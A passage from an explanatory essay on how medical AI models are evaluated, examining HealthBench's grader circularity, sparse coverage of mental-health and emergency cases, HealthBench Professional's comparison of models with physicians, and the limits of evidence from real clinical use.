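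The results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are consistent with this concern. Scores on the physician-consensus criteria dropped much less when the grader came from the same model family as the training judge than with either unrelated grader.

An unrelated grader removes the circularity in the grading but not in the criteria. Removing that too requires criteria from other physicians, such as those in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 physician-curated criteria for each of its 2,500 cases. The blinded physician comparisons of Quark and ResidencyRL avoid both problems because the physicians judged the answers themselves.

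### What an average hides

HealthBench's 5,000 conversations do not represent the patients a clinic sees. Liu and Liu (2025) found in *Dissecting HealthBench* that most are synthetic and 85 per cent are in English. Of the 1,030 that mention the patient's age, only 14.3 per cent concern people over 65. The conditions mentioned most often are hypersensitivity (allergic reactions), dehydration and diabetes, in that order. Liu and Liu consider this mix useful for testing a chatbot for the public because it reflects what people ask about more than what doctors treat.

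The conversations mention 521 medicines a total of 1,429 times, or fewer than three times each on average. A model could therefore make a serious mistake with one medicine with little effect on its score.

*Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), a study published in *BMJ Mental Health* and by RAND, a policy research institute, examined mental health in detail. It identified 332 conversations on the subject. The shares for four conditions are given below, and the counts and effects on the score are calculated from them.

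| Topic | Share of mental health conversations | Approximate number | Largest possible effect on the HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | 26.8% | 89 | 1.8 points |
| Suicidal crisis | 4.5% | 15 | 0.3 points |
| Eating disorders | 1.5% | 5 | 0.1 points |
| Psychosis | 0.9% | 3 | 0.06 points |

The last column shows how much the overall score would drop if a model's score fell from 100 to 0 on every conversation about the topic. A model could give useless answers to every suicidal user and lose only 0.3 points, which is less than the usual difference between two papers' scores for the same model.

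Reporting these topics separately would help, but there are too few cases on each to establish safety. If a model handled all 15 suicidal crises correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it answered all three psychosis cases correctly, its true failure rate for psychosis could be as high as 63 per cent. The scorers' expertise also matters, and according to *Mindbench.ai*, a platform for evaluating models in mental health, clinicians from outside mental health scored most of HealthBench's mental health cases.

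The study also compared scores for mental health with overall scores in a sample of 500 conversations. Mental health scores ranged from 3.4 points below the overall score to 4.7 points above it, depending on the system. Even if the sample included all 332 mental health conversations, the margin of error would be about 3 points, assuming scores on individual conversations have a standard deviation of 30. The topic counts are therefore stronger evidence for separate reporting than these differences. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) has since turned HealthBench's mental health conversations into a separate benchmark, reviewed by clinicians and graded by models from several companies.

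ProMedical-Bench, which has 230 safety comparisons, also has few questions on urgent care. Emergency medicine makes up 2.1 per cent of its 795 questions, or about 17, compared with 29.9 per cent for internal medicine.

Ren's project shows how separate safety scores can change a decision. Ren compared two models small enough to run on a phone. The more helpful one made dangerous errors, so Ren chose the other, which was about twice as faithful to its medical sources. A single average of helpfulness and safety could have favoured the more dangerous model. A new prompt then reduced how often the chosen model merely told the user to see a doctor, from about a third of questions to 3 per cent, with almost no increase in unsafe answers.

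### HealthBench Professional and the physicians' score

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinicians' own requests for help with consultations, documentation and medical research. *InclusionMed* (2026) gives its size as 525 cases. About a third come from physicians who were deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also asked physicians to answer the requests themselves, with unlimited time and access to the internet. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists these scores:

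| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

GPT-5.4's lead over physicians is probably real, though small. The same model scored 10.9 points higher inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, which adds a search of medical literature. The Decoder cautions that it is unclear how much of this gain comes from the clinical tools and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark. OpenAI wrote the test, and GPT-5.4 is the grader, so the model scored its own answers.

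Some features of the test worked against the models. OpenAI included 3.5 times as many difficult conversations as a random selection would have contained, choosing ones that its own recent models did poorly on. The test also deducts about 1.5 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. An answer of 5,778 characters, the average length after training in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, would lose about 11 points. Longer answers alone therefore do not explain why the models outscored physicians.

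Even so, a model can outscore physicians on a rubric without being a better physician. The physicians' score of 43.7 means that their answers earned less than half of the available points on criteria that other physicians had written. Some of those answers may have been poor, but the rubrics may also give points for more than a competent physician would normally write. On the invented rubric for the man with chest pain, a physician who replies "This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now" earns 20 of 27 points. A model that also asks about his medicines earns all 27, although this would hardly make him safer before the ambulance arrives.

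Physicians also rarely work by writing one complete answer to a written question. They examine the patient, notice misunderstandings and correct their advice later. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, therefore treats physicians' online answers as a realistic baseline rather than the limit of what physicians can do.

OpenAI later compared answers without relying only on rubrics. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* reports that a panel of physicians rated answers by GPT-5.5 Instant, a newer model, above other physicians' answers across 3,500 reviewed responses. The model also missed fewer warning signs. Physicians' direct judgements are better evidence than another model's score, but OpenAI ran this comparison itself and had not published the results for outside review. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats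 doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant also matches its more expensive models on HealthBench Professional.

### Evidence from real care

The studies of rubric training described so far tested written answers or simulated consultations. None tracked what happened to patients after they received the advice. ResidencyRL came closest, but language models played its patients.

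Before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, physicians tried it in 6,924 conversations during their everyday clinical work and rated 99.6 per cent of its responses safe and accurate. At that rate, about 4,000 responses in every million would not be rated safe and accurate. The ratings also depend on physicians noticing errors, and a missing test or diagnosis is harder to notice than a false statement.

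*OpenAI o1 model outperforms human doctors in ER diagnoses* (Shah, 2026) describes a study in *Science* that used the records of real emergency patients. When patients first arrived, OpenAI's o1 gave the exact or nearly exact diagnosis in 67 per cent of cases, compared with roughly 50 to 55 per cent for physicians. This is stronger evidence than a result on invented cases, but the model only read written records and did not treat anyone. Because the study tested a general reasoning model, it is not evidence for rubric rewards or a safety veto.

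Whether a model helps a patient depends on what the patient mentions and whether they follow the advice, as well as on the advice itself. Suppose that 70 per cent of people with an emergency mention the crucial symptom, the model gives the right advice in 95 per cent of those conversations, and 80 per cent of those people follow it. Only 53 per cent of the people with an emergency would then act on the right advice. Raising the model's accuracy to 99 per cent would increase this to 55 per cent. If the model instead asked better questions, so that 85 per cent mentioned the symptom, it would increase to 65 per cent. HealthBench mostly measures whether the model gives the right advice, since each conversation already contains whatever the user has chosen to mention.

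A prospective study could measure the whole sequence by following patients from the time they ask for advice. It would need to record how many people with an emergency sought care in time and how many others went to hospital unnecessarily. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 53 to 65 per cent, it would need about 260 people with an emergency in each group. If one user in 50 had an emergency, it would have to recruit about 13,000 people per group. Ren had planned a much smaller field test in Zanzibar, but it could not go ahead, so the assistant has no results from clinical use.
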